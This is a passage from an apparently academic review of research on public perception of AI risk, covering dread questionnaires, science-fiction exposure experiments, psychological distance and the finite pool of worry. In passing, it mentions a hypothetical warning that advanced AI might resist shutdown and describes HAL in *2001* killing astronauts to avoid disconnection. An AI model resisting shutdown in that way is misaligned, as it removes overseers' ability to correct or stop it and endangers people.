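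One of Gigerenzer's studies supports both sides. He and his colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer, and only 21% answered correctly. After training in how to turn the probabilities into counts of women, 87% did. The question had a clear correct answer and most of the doctors first got it wrong, as defenders of the programme would expect, but brief training removed most of the errors. In another study, students who took a two-hour course in the same method still got 90% of answers right three months later.

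The method works because counts make the calculation easier, but someone has to supply the numbers. For mammograms, they can come from the records of past patients, and people could learn about AI fraud similarly from counts of victims. No such records exist for human extinction, and nobody will get feedback on an estimate of it in time to improve the next one. Estimating the risk of extinction is in this respect more like the written problems that Gigerenzer criticises for leaving out experience than the experiments in which people learned to judge well.

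## Questionnaire studies of dread

Writers who think the public is too alarmed about AI often blame dread. In risk research, a dread risk is a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. Psychologists developed the idea by asking people to rate hazards in questionnaires. The questions had no correct answers, so the ratings alone cannot show that dread is an error.

### How ratings become two factors

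People often see nuclear power as more dangerous than driving, though car crashes kill far more people. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies to find out why people react so differently to different hazards.

Participants rated each item on nine seven-point scales. They judged how voluntary, new and immediate the risk was, how well scientists and the people exposed to it understood it, and whether personal skill could prevent harm. They also judged whether it killed people one at a time or many at once, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and whether people could think about it calmly or dreaded it.

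The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard. They then used factor analysis, which finds scales that rise and fall together and combines them into fewer scores, called factors. The averages in this table are invented.

| Hazard | Dread | Kills many at once | New | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dam failures | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| A new sweetener | 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
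| An engineered virus | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The first two columns are nearly interchangeable (their correlation is 0.98), and so are the last two (0.92), but dread and newness are uncorrelated. Factor analysis would therefore reduce the four columns to two factors. The researcher then names them, perhaps "dread" and "unknown".

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the original study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of the hazards by perceived risk was much the same as 35 years earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales. The dread factor combined gut-level dread with catastrophic potential, lack of control, involuntariness and the likelihood of death. In the 1978 data, lack of control and involuntariness had belonged mainly to the other factor, so the meaning of "dread" depends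 partly on who answers the questionnaire.

The two factors also predicted 60% of the variation in perceived risk between the 30 hazards. Hazards that scored higher on dread seemed riskier, but those that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed less risky, which counts against the idea that people fear AI because it is mysterious. But newness predicted higher perceived risk once the researchers held the other scales constant, so the evidence on new technologies is mixed.

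People can also rate a hazard as very risky without dreading it much. Participants gave smoking a risk score of 56, close to nuclear power's 64, although they considered smoking voluntary, controllable and fairly ordinary.

### Differences between hazards and differences between people

Averaging hides disagreement between people. Suppose the dread averages in the first table came from three people, who also rated how risky each hazard was overall. These ratings are invented too.

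| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders: dread | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ladders: risk | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Virus: dread | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Virus: risk | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

On average, the virus scores higher than ladders on both dread and risk. But Cara, who dreads the virus most, gives it the lowest risk rating. Concluding from the averages that the people who dread the virus most also think it the riskiest would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages.

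The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made the main statistical criticism of the method. He wrote in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) that the factors explain about 20% of the variation in perceived risk when researchers analyse individuals' ratings, compared with 60% or more when they analyse averages.

Part of that drop comes from comparing people instead of hazards. Ann, Ben and Cara each rate the virus as both more dreadful and riskier than ladders, so dread predicts risk when we compare hazards, even without averaging. It fails only when we compare people. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) separated the effect of averaging from the effect of comparing people in a study in Santiago, Chile. Using individual ratings instead of averages reduced how much the factors explained,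 and comparing people instead of hazards reduced it by a similar amount. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that such factors explain individuals' judgments better than researchers had expected, so 20% may be too low for some groups and hazards.

The 60% figure describes differences between hazards, so it can support the claim that the public fears AI more than cars because AI is a dread risk. For the claim that some Americans are more alarmed about AI than others because they dread it more, the relevant figure is the 20%, which describes differences between people. It leaves about four-fifths of that variation to other causes and random error. Neither percentage can show that the public fears AI more than it should.

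Even the 60% may not measure the influence of dread. Sjöberg thinks dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk. A person who reads the evidence and concludes that AI could kill millions will naturally then rate it as catastrophic, deadly and dreadful. He also found that, in some data, the belief that a technology tampers with nature accounted for what dread had seemed to explain.

### AI on the scales

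Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as high in novelty and low in perceived control, but they took this description from earlier work and did not measure it. They sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The group they call "Extreme Alarm" made up 29% of the public, and the "Moderate Skeptics" made up 18%. The other two groups were in between or ambivalent.

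People in the more worried groups also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as bigger problems. AI's special features cannot easily explain this, because drunk driving is neither new nor mysterious. Some people may worry more than others, or be quicker to call anything in a survey a major problem. Rafe and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's worldviews.

The German survey of 71 statements about AI in ten years did not ask about dread, but its ratings are closer to those of the 1978 study. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports the public's answers in full. The table shows the three statements with the highest perceived personal risk and two others, on a scale from −100% to +100%.

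| In ten years, AI … | Perceived risk | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68.4% | +67.7% |
| supervises our private life | +67.1% | +55.6% |
| determines warfare | +66.4% | +23.8% |
| administers justice in legal matters | +64.6% | −28.7% |
| destroys humanity | +42.3% | −19.8% |

The destruction of humanity came well below AI judges in these ratings, though it should have come first if catastrophic potential drove them. Participants thought AI judges were even less likely, so low probability does not fully explain the ranking. Several of the developments near the top would give AI power over people who had not agreed to it, which suggests that control and consent mattered more than the number of deaths. Participants also had to choose the most important aim for governing AI, and 45% chose human control and supervision, while 13% chose transparency, the next most popular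 aim.

Across the 71 averages, perceived risk alone explains 64% of the variation in how positively participants judged the developments overall, and perceived benefit alone explains 82%. Together they explain 96%. Their contributions overlap because developments that seemed riskier also tended to seem less useful. Adding risk to benefit raises the explained variation by about 15 percentage points, while adding benefit to risk raises it by about 32. A theory of public attitudes that considers only fear therefore omits the stronger predictor.

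The 96% figure also describes averages, but here the relationship stays fairly strong among individuals. Perceived risk explains about half of the differences between people's overall judgments of AI, and perceived benefit about three-quarters. But participants may have been expressing a single general impression each time, as the affect heuristic predicts. Their ratings of personal risk and of harm to society correlated at 0.93, so high that the researchers dropped the question about harm to society from their analysis. Age, gender and readiness to use technology and AI together explained only 6% of the differences in how much risk people saw.

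Where AI falls on the scales also depends on which harm people have in mind. In 1999, Sjöberg and his colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Swedes about information technology risks, including computer viruses and credit card fraud. Respondents thought these were mainly risks to other people. Sjöberg had usually found this with smoking and other habits people believe they can control, and much less with nuclear power. Fraud that uses AI may look similar, since a careful person can hope to avoid it. Human extinction would score near the extreme for catastrophe, fatality and lack of individual control, so a single rating for "AI" would mix two very different risks.

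### Whether dread is a mistake

Slovic defends many of the reactions these questionnaires record. He argues that people care about more than the expected number of deaths, including whether those at risk have consented, whether they can protect themselves, who benefits and whether a single event could be catastrophic. He considers these legitimate concerns that experts' calculations often omit.

In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) replies that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law follows the statistics. The researchers supplied the scales in Slovic's studies, so the participants did not raise consent and control themselves. People may call a hazard dreadful simply because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it kills many people. On one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth for perceived risk and marijuana 85th. Consent and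 control can hardly explain so large a gap, but a belief that smoking kills far more people can.

If Sunstein is right, governments that legislate in response to dread will often spend money on small dangers and neglect larger ones. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) argue that governments give in to public pressure and, like individuals, neglect probability. Their examples include shark attacks and terrorism.

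But Sunstein (1997), in *Bad Deaths*, accepts special concern about deaths that involve unusual suffering, that result from risks imposed on outsiders, or that fall unfairly on some groups. He is more sceptical of special concern about risks that people seem unable to control, because people can avoid nearly any risk by giving something up, so risks differ mainly in how much people must give up to avoid them.

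Sunstein can reasonably ask why 200 deaths in one plane crash should count for more than 200 deaths in separate car crashes. Extinction is a hard case for this debate because the size of the catastrophe is the harm itself. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so a regulator who counted only deaths and gave no weight to dread would still have to treat the danger as seriously as a disease certain to kill that many people.

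Slovic's considerations would add to the concern, because nobody could opt out of extinction, most people never agreed to the risk, and nobody would survive to rebuild. Sunstein's own exceptions would also add to it, because AI companies would be imposing the risk on billions of outsiders while their owners and customers took much of the benefit.

The disagreement returns when the probability is in doubt. If a life-saving technology had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be eight deaths, and a government that halted it would probably do more harm than good. Sjöberg reports that once people think a disaster has some small chance of happening, its severity influences them more than its probability. If that is true of AI, people may neglect probability, as Sunstein fears.

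The scales also mix values with beliefs about facts. Someone who objects to a risk because nobody consented to it is expressing a value, and no discovery about AI could prove the objection false. But the belief that nobody can control AI is a factual claim, and it may be wrong. No individual can stop the development of more powerful systems, but governments might be able to, though this would mean losing the systems' benefits. Critics can call dread an error if they show that it depends on a false belief of this kind.

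### Driving after 11 September 2001

The best-known evidence that dread can lead to deaths comes from American travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many people avoided flying, and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) that some of them drove instead, which is more dangerous over the same distance. He estimated that in the next three months, more Americans died on the road because they avoided flying than passengers had died on the four hijacked planes.

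Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* describes Gigerenzer's evidence. The miles Americans drove each month rose by nearly 3% in the last quarter of 2001, with the largest increases on rural interstate highways, where long-distance drivers would be. Road deaths, which had followed a consistent monthly pattern since 1996, rose substantially. Estimates of the extra deaths in those three months range from 353 to 1,018, depending on how many would have occurred anyway. He later estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over a full year.

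In a comment with the same main title, Kuss objected that Gigerenzer risked the ecological fallacy. National totals cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown, and something else may have made the roads more dangerous. Su and colleagues questioned whether there was any increase to explain. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (2019) reports their finding that Americans did not drive significantly more in those months than in the same months of 1999 and 2000. Fatal accidents were somewhat more frequent, but the overall increase was not statistically significant. But a comparison with only two earlier years could easily miss a rise of 3%, so these results are weak evidence that there was no increase.

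Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer answered with regional data in *9/11, Act II* (2012). Road deaths rose more in some regions than in others, and increases in driving best explained the differences. This makes it more plausible that a shift to driving caused the extra deaths, although the data still do not identify the people who switched. Driving increased more near New York, where earlier research had found the most stress, but opportunities to drive mattered more than closeness to the city. Fear seems to have changed behaviour mostly where driving was a convenient alternative.

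Even if the extra deaths are real, dread may not explain all of them. Some travellers may have wanted to avoid new security queues, and others may have believed that more hijackings were likely. Gigerenzer counted the deaths afterwards, but travellers in October 2001 had to decide without knowing whether there would be another attack.

The case shows how fear of one danger can push people towards a greater one, and critics of alarm about AI would need to identify a similar substitution. For instance, patients might refuse an accurate diagnosis by AI and accept a worse one from a doctor. The German survey gives little sign that fear of AI extends to medical diagnosis. Participants rated it the most useful of the 71 AI developments that Brauner and colleagues described, and less risky than average.

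## Tests of whether science fiction makes people fear AI

Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about autonomous weapons, wondered whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS, 2018). Questionnaires about dread can't be used to settle this, because they record how people feel about a hazard but not where the feeling came from. Researchers have instead run experiments that remind people of films, and surveys that compare heavy and light viewers of science fiction. Most of this work predates ChatGPT. The studies measured attitudes to weapons, robots or AI in general, and none of the experiments measured how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was.

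### The phrase "killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets call them "killer robots", and critics have accused them of scaring the public with images from films. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered a question that described the weapons in dry military language, and half answered one about "lethal robots". A second question, about the campaign for a ban, mentioned either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% opposed them strongly.

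Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller test in 2018, which they summarise for Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half answered them afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of the films. Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on views in the sample as a whole. The two reports may share data, so the second does not necessarily replicate the first.

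These results rule out a large effect but not a small one. With 500 people in each group, a survey has about a four in five chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points, but it could easily miss one of three points. Both groups may also have had the films in mind, because someone who reads about a machine that selects human targets may think of the Terminator without a reminder.

However, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), by a researcher who ran a similar experiment, reports that support for these weapons rises when questions present them as more necessary. People seem to respond more to reasons for using the weapons than to a frightening name.

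Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. The first finding is only a correlation, but the second is better evidence that science fiction influenced their views, because participants' tastes did not determine the order of the questions. However, the pattern appeared only among the keenest fans, and differences found in small subgroups are sometimes due to chance.

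When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Instead, they gave philosophical, moral and tactical objections. Young and Carpenter conclude that people mostly fear the weapons themselves. This is plausible, but people do not always know where their fears come from, so participants may have been unaware of science fiction's influence.

### Pictures of the Terminator

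Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran the largest experiment on film images, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. After everyone read a short definition of AI, the researchers randomly gave each person one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures.

One group read that, according to some people, AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read that, according to some people, AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both texts, and a fourth read neither. Participants also saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, two real personal robots, or villains from films, or saw no pictures. The villains were Ultron, a murderous AI from an *Avengers* film, and the Terminator, shown with the logo of Skynet, the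 AI behind it.

Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. If they made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). The texts mattered a little more. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful text, 2.41 after the warning and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the hopeful text and the warning was statistically significant.

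The effect of the pictures depended on the text (p = 0.01). Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful text and saw the virtual assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the warning and saw the film villains.

This gap of 0.48 does not isolate the effect of frightening films, because the two groups also read different texts. They are also the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Even if neither the texts nor the pictures had any effect, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest groups.

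It is fairer to compare people who read the same text. Judging by the published averages, those who read the warning without seeing the villains scored about 2.5, so the villains lowered support by roughly a quarter of a point. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not know what to conclude from a picture until they read a matching text. If so, film images can strengthen a fear that someone has put into words but have little effect alone.

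The participants saw a few still pictures once and gave their opinions straight away, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of decades of familiarity with the Terminator.

### People who watch more science fiction

Surveys of viewing habits can capture years of exposure, but people choose what they watch. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. Those who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes (a correlation of −0.28). None of the films with menacing robots, including *The Terminator*, was significantly linked to attitudes in either direction. Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were linked to more positive attitudes.

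Nearly half of these participants were at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, so they were not typical of the public. Riek and colleagues also acknowledge that science fiction fans may already have been interested in technology. If robot films make everyone slightly more afraid of robots, but people who like robots watch far more of these films, the heaviest viewers could still be the least afraid.

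Fans were more favourable to robots in this survey and more hostile to autonomous weapons in Young and Carpenter's. The two results are compatible, since someone can want a robot to clean the house and object to one that kills people. But they make it hard to attribute a single effect on "fear of AI" to science fiction.

Following the same people over time can reduce the problem of taste. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, resurveyed 1,205 participants from the picture experiment about six months later. People who had always liked technology would probably have supported AI in the first survey too, so the researchers looked at what predicted a change in support. How often people watched science fiction did not predict a change, and it had no significant link with their support in the first survey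 either.

Viewing did predict change when combined with other habits. The table shows the support for AI that the researchers' statistical model predicts in the second survey, on the same 0-to-4 scale.

| | Does not watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
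| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Regular viewers who followed the news became more favourable to AI, while those who often discussed technology became less favourable. Brewer and colleagues found that news coverage in 2020 presented AI as progress more often than as a danger, and they suggest that this made the films' threats seem exaggerated. They speculate that conversations may have focused on the menacing films because these are more dramatic. They did not record what people read or said, and the combinations of viewing with news use or discussion explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support. The pattern among news followers may no longer hold if coverage has become more negative since 2020.

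The first survey also asked what came to mind when people thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named the *Terminator* films or Skynet. Another 56 mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world. People who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else did. However, 29% said "robots", and some may have got that idea from films, since most of the AI people used in 2020 had no body.

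*Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020) came closer to testing the availability heuristic by measuring what people could recall. Banks asked 410 American adults to name robot characters and then judge a real humanoid robot in a video. The number of characters they recalled did not predict their judgments, although the published statistics imply that this analysis included only 49 people. How good and sympathetic they found the characters was modestly linked to how they judged the robot. Commonly named characters included R2-D2 and Wall-E as well as the Terminator, so the film robots that come to mind are not always frightening.

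### Images that reach people who never saw the films

Science fiction films may influence people who have never watched them. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. Only 15 liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being asked. Some knew about machine takeovers only from internet jokes or other people. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If the films do influence non-viewers, surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers will underestimate the films' effect, because they assume non-viewers are unaffected.

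Vicsek and Pinter asked students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what they expected to happen. Most found the bad future easier to describe. Their bad futures included burning cities and wars against robots, but their good futures were often little more than better health care and help with housework.

Tversky and Kahneman speculated that a future seems more likely when people can easily construct a story about it. These students, however, mostly considered the vivid disasters unlikely or 100 to 200 years away, and thought the dull improvements more achievable. Most said that the films exaggerate real problems, and only two of the 60 considered them highly realistic. The interviews count against a simple version of the availability explanation, in which vivid images become beliefs. They do not rule out a weaker influence, since the students might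 have thought an AI disaster even less likely if they had grown up without such films.

The students in the second group relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools such as ChatGPT. Using AI made the films look exaggerated to some of them, while others thought AI's rapid progress made the films more believable.

Asking people whether films have influenced them is not a reliable test. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026) reports that 67.5% of 151 students at a university in Jammu, India, called science-fiction films a primary influence on their views of AI. But of the eight students in Budapest who denied any such influence, seven mentioned science fiction spontaneously. Mentioning a film does not prove influence either. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008), a study of British discussions of new technologies, found that people used fiction more to illustrate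 a point than as a source of facts, so someone who says "like the *Matrix*" may only be using the film as shorthand.

### Whether fiction makes warnings sound absurd

Films could also make people worry too little if a real warning sounds silly because it resembles a film. Vicsek and Pinter raise this possibility, and a few of their students said that the films' gloom had made them more positive about AI. Carpenter similarly suggests in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that the silliness of science-fiction metaphors can make arguments between policy experts less tense.

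Carpenter's wording experiment partly tested this idea. When a reader of her blog objected that "killer robots" trivialises a serious issue, she replied that she had considered both that possibility and the possibility that the term frightens people, and had found little effect either way. However, a label that frightens some people and amuses as many others would leave the average response unchanged.

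In the picture experiment, people who saw the Terminator beside a warning about AI supported AI less than people who read the warning without it. This is some evidence against the idea that the Terminator makes such warnings look ridiculous, because that should have made people support AI more. But the researchers measured support for AI, and people can support a technology while taking warnings about it seriously.

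A direct test would give everyone the same warning, such as a scientist's statement that advanced AI systems might resist being shut down, and show a random half a picture of the Terminator with it. Everyone would then rate how credible the scientist was and how likely the danger was. None of the studies described here did this. The results would be useful to editors, who have illustrated articles about a ban on autonomous weapons with robots from the *Terminator* films.

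### A decisive study

To find out whether films make people fear AI, researchers would need to control what people watch for much longer than a few minutes. They could recruit people who have seen little science fiction and randomly assign them to four groups, each of which would watch a film a week for three months. The first group would watch films about menacing AI, and the second would watch films about friendly AI. The third would watch films as frightening as the first group's but without AI, to check whether frightening films make people more anxious in general. The fourth would watch comedies.

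Six months after the last film, the researchers would ask participants separately about the chance of an AI catastrophe, their worry, their priorities and their views on policy. They would also ask what came to mind when participants thought about AI. If availability is the cause, the menacing films should change what comes to mind first, and the people for whom this changes most should also raise their estimates most. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, the study would need about 1,570 people in each group, or more than 6,000 across all groups.

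Even three months of watching films is short compared with a lifetime. To study longer exposure, researchers could look for cases where chance determined who could see these films, such as a television channel that showed them and reached some districts years before their neighbours. If people who grew up with the channel were more afraid of AI decades later, their taste in films could not explain the difference, although the channel's other programmes might.

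Even clear evidence that films make people more afraid of AI would not prove that films mislead them. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills astronauts after learning that they may disconnect it. The scene could introduce viewers to a possibility worth considering, that a machine might resist being switched off.

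## Psychological distance and the finite pool of worry: from climate change to AI

Some writers think people are calm about AI because its worst dangers feel remote, or because other worries leave no room for worry about AI. Climate campaigners used both explanations for public inaction long before extinction from AI made the news, so psychologists have had years to test them.

### From distance to abstraction

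Psychological distance is how remote something feels in time, place, likelihood or social closeness. According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed from the late 1990s, people think about distant things more abstractly. For example, someone who plans to run a marathon next year may think about getting fit, but the night before the race they think about which socks to wear and what to eat for breakfast.

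Writers on climate change added a second step, that people do little about threats that feel distant and abstract. Wiggins makes much the same argument about extinction from AI. But the theory itself does not include this step. According to *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, it implies that closeness changes how people make decisions but should not by itself make them more willing to act. Abstract thinking might even help a campaign, because signing a petition is more stirring when people think of it as "protecting our grandchildren" than as "filling in a form".

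The first step is also in doubt. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) tested it on 11,775 people at 78 laboratories. Participants imagined everyday activities and chose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" (concrete) or "securing the house" (abstract). Two of the four experiments repeated well-known studies, and the other two adapted the same method. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means people chose more abstract descriptions when the activity was distant, as the theory predicts.

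| Kind of distance | Near version | Distant version | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | Participant's own city | Faraway city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance | 5% chance | No original | 0.03 |
| Social | Someone similar | Someone dissimilar | No original | −0.27 |

Distance in time increased the number of abstract answers by an average of about a third of an answer out of 19. The negative effect of social distance disappeared once the researchers controlled for how flattering the descriptions sounded. The abstract descriptions sounded more flattering, and people prefer to flatter those who resemble them. Weak wording does not explain the results, since participants who rated the near and distant versions found them very different. The original study of time had only 32 participants.

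Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive and that some translations changed the meaning of the materials. They also reported a new experiment in which temporal distance had an effect. Inattention probably explains little, because the effect of time stayed at 0.08 when Calderon's team excluded everyone who had misremembered the instructions. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

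These results weaken one explanation of calm about AI. If cutting an event's likelihood from 95% to 5% barely changes how abstractly people think about it, then people's belief that extinction is unlikely probably isn't what makes it seem abstract. It may seem abstract for another reason, for example because nobody has experienced anything like it. But the experiments concerned chores like locking doors, and nobody knows whether people think about the end of humanity in the same way.

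### Whether people see climate change as distant

Even if a theory is wrong about abstraction, it can still be right that people neglect distant threats. But most people do not seem to see climate change as distant. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed opinion polls, studies of whether people who see climate change as distant do less about it, and experiments that tried to make it feel closer.

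Most respondents in the 27 polls, which came from countries including China, Britain, the United States and Australia, thought that climate change was happening now and nearby. The environmental magazine Grist gives some of the figures. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans already thought the effects had begun. In 2019, 41% of 150,000 people in 142 countries called climate change a "very serious threat" to their own country over the next 20 years. An influential British survey from 2011, *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, found that more than half of respondents expected to see effects where they lived. Van Valkengoed told Grist that other writers often cite it as finding the opposite.

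The link between distance and inaction was also inconsistent. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the psychologist Ben Newell notes that some studies found more support for climate action among people who thought climate change was affecting faraway places. This makes sense if people act partly out of concern for others.

Finally, the review examined 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer, for instance by showing people videos of local rather than distant damage. More than 80% found no evidence that this increased action or support for it. Some of these experiments may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but a strategy that works reliably should have succeeded more often. Campaigners had adopted the strategy anyway, and only 6% of the guides that recommended talking about local effects mentioned that the evidence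 was weak.

Newell also notes that the share of Australians who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24% to 42% between 2018 and 2022, almost certainly in part because of the bushfires of 2019–20. The fires gave Australians new evidence of what climate change could do to them. A supporter of the theory might say that the fires also reduced psychological distance, but Newell thinks that the idea of distance adds nothing to the explanation.

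AI risk differs from climate change because many people place its worst outcome far away. The German public tended to doubt that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, and the students interviewed in Budapest often put such disasters a century or two in the future. If these beliefs about whether and when a disaster will happen are correct, it is reasonable to treat the danger as less urgent. If they are wrong, the mistake is about AI rather than about how the mind handles distance. A critic who blames psychological distance would need to find people who expect a catastrophe soon and still treat it as remote.

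### The finite pool of worry

Even people who see a danger as close may have too much else to worry about. The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that growing concern about one threat reduces concern about others. It derives from work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who asked people in 1991 whether they would prefer emotional events to fall on the same day or on different days. People tended to prefer bad events to fall on different days. Linville and Fischer suggested that we have limited resources for coping with losses, and that those resources take time to recover.

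The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to threats, most influentially in a 2006 article on why global warming did not yet scare people. If worry is limited, a new fear about jobs or terrorism should reduce worry about the climate. But coping with two losses on one day is different from worrying about two losses that may never happen, so this extension needed its own evidence.

Some early evidence supported the finite pool of worry hypothesis. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, describe a study of Argentine farmers in which greater concern about the climate went with less concern about politics. They also report that studies in Britain and the United States found some support for it in the recession that began in 2008, when concern about climate change fell.

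The recession is a weak test of the finite pool of worry, though. In the British study, people's lower concern partly took the form of doubt that climate change was real. A shortage of emotional energy could explain why people worried less, but not why they would change their minds about the facts. People who fear for their jobs may instead find reasons to dismiss a problem that looks expensive to solve.

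The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test because it was sudden, frightening and hard to ignore. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Of four ratings of how serious climate change was, only the one for "you and your family" changed significantly, falling by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

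People rated climate change as almost equally serious during the pandemic, but they talked about it much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

Evensen and colleagues asked people how serious climate change was, not how much it worried them. News of school climate strikes and Australian fires may also have raised concern before the pandemic and hidden a later fall in concern. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tested the hypothesis more directly by asking people in the United States, Italy and China about worry itself. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. The researchers, who included Weber, concluded that people may have a finite pool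 of attention but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), an early report on the same project, found that when a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. The comparison followed changes within the same person, so the result is harder to explain by some people being more anxious in general. One fear may spread to others, or a frightening year may raise several fears at once.

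Results elsewhere were mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. They also cite an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policy. In their own telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 52% said the war had completely changed their lives, yet 49% were worried about suffering within three years from extreme weather linked to climate change. Ukrainians might have worried more about the climate in peacetime, but the war had clearly not used up their capacity for worry.

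The difference between worry and attention helps to interpret polls about AI. Few voters named AI as a top issue in The Argument's poll, but they could name only two issues, which limited the concerns they could report. Limited attention can explain the low ranking even if voters judge the danger correctly, although they may still divide their attention badly.

### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

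In the debate about AI, the "distraction hypothesis" is a version of the finite pool of worry. Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw concern away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

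Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To make the headlines consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*.

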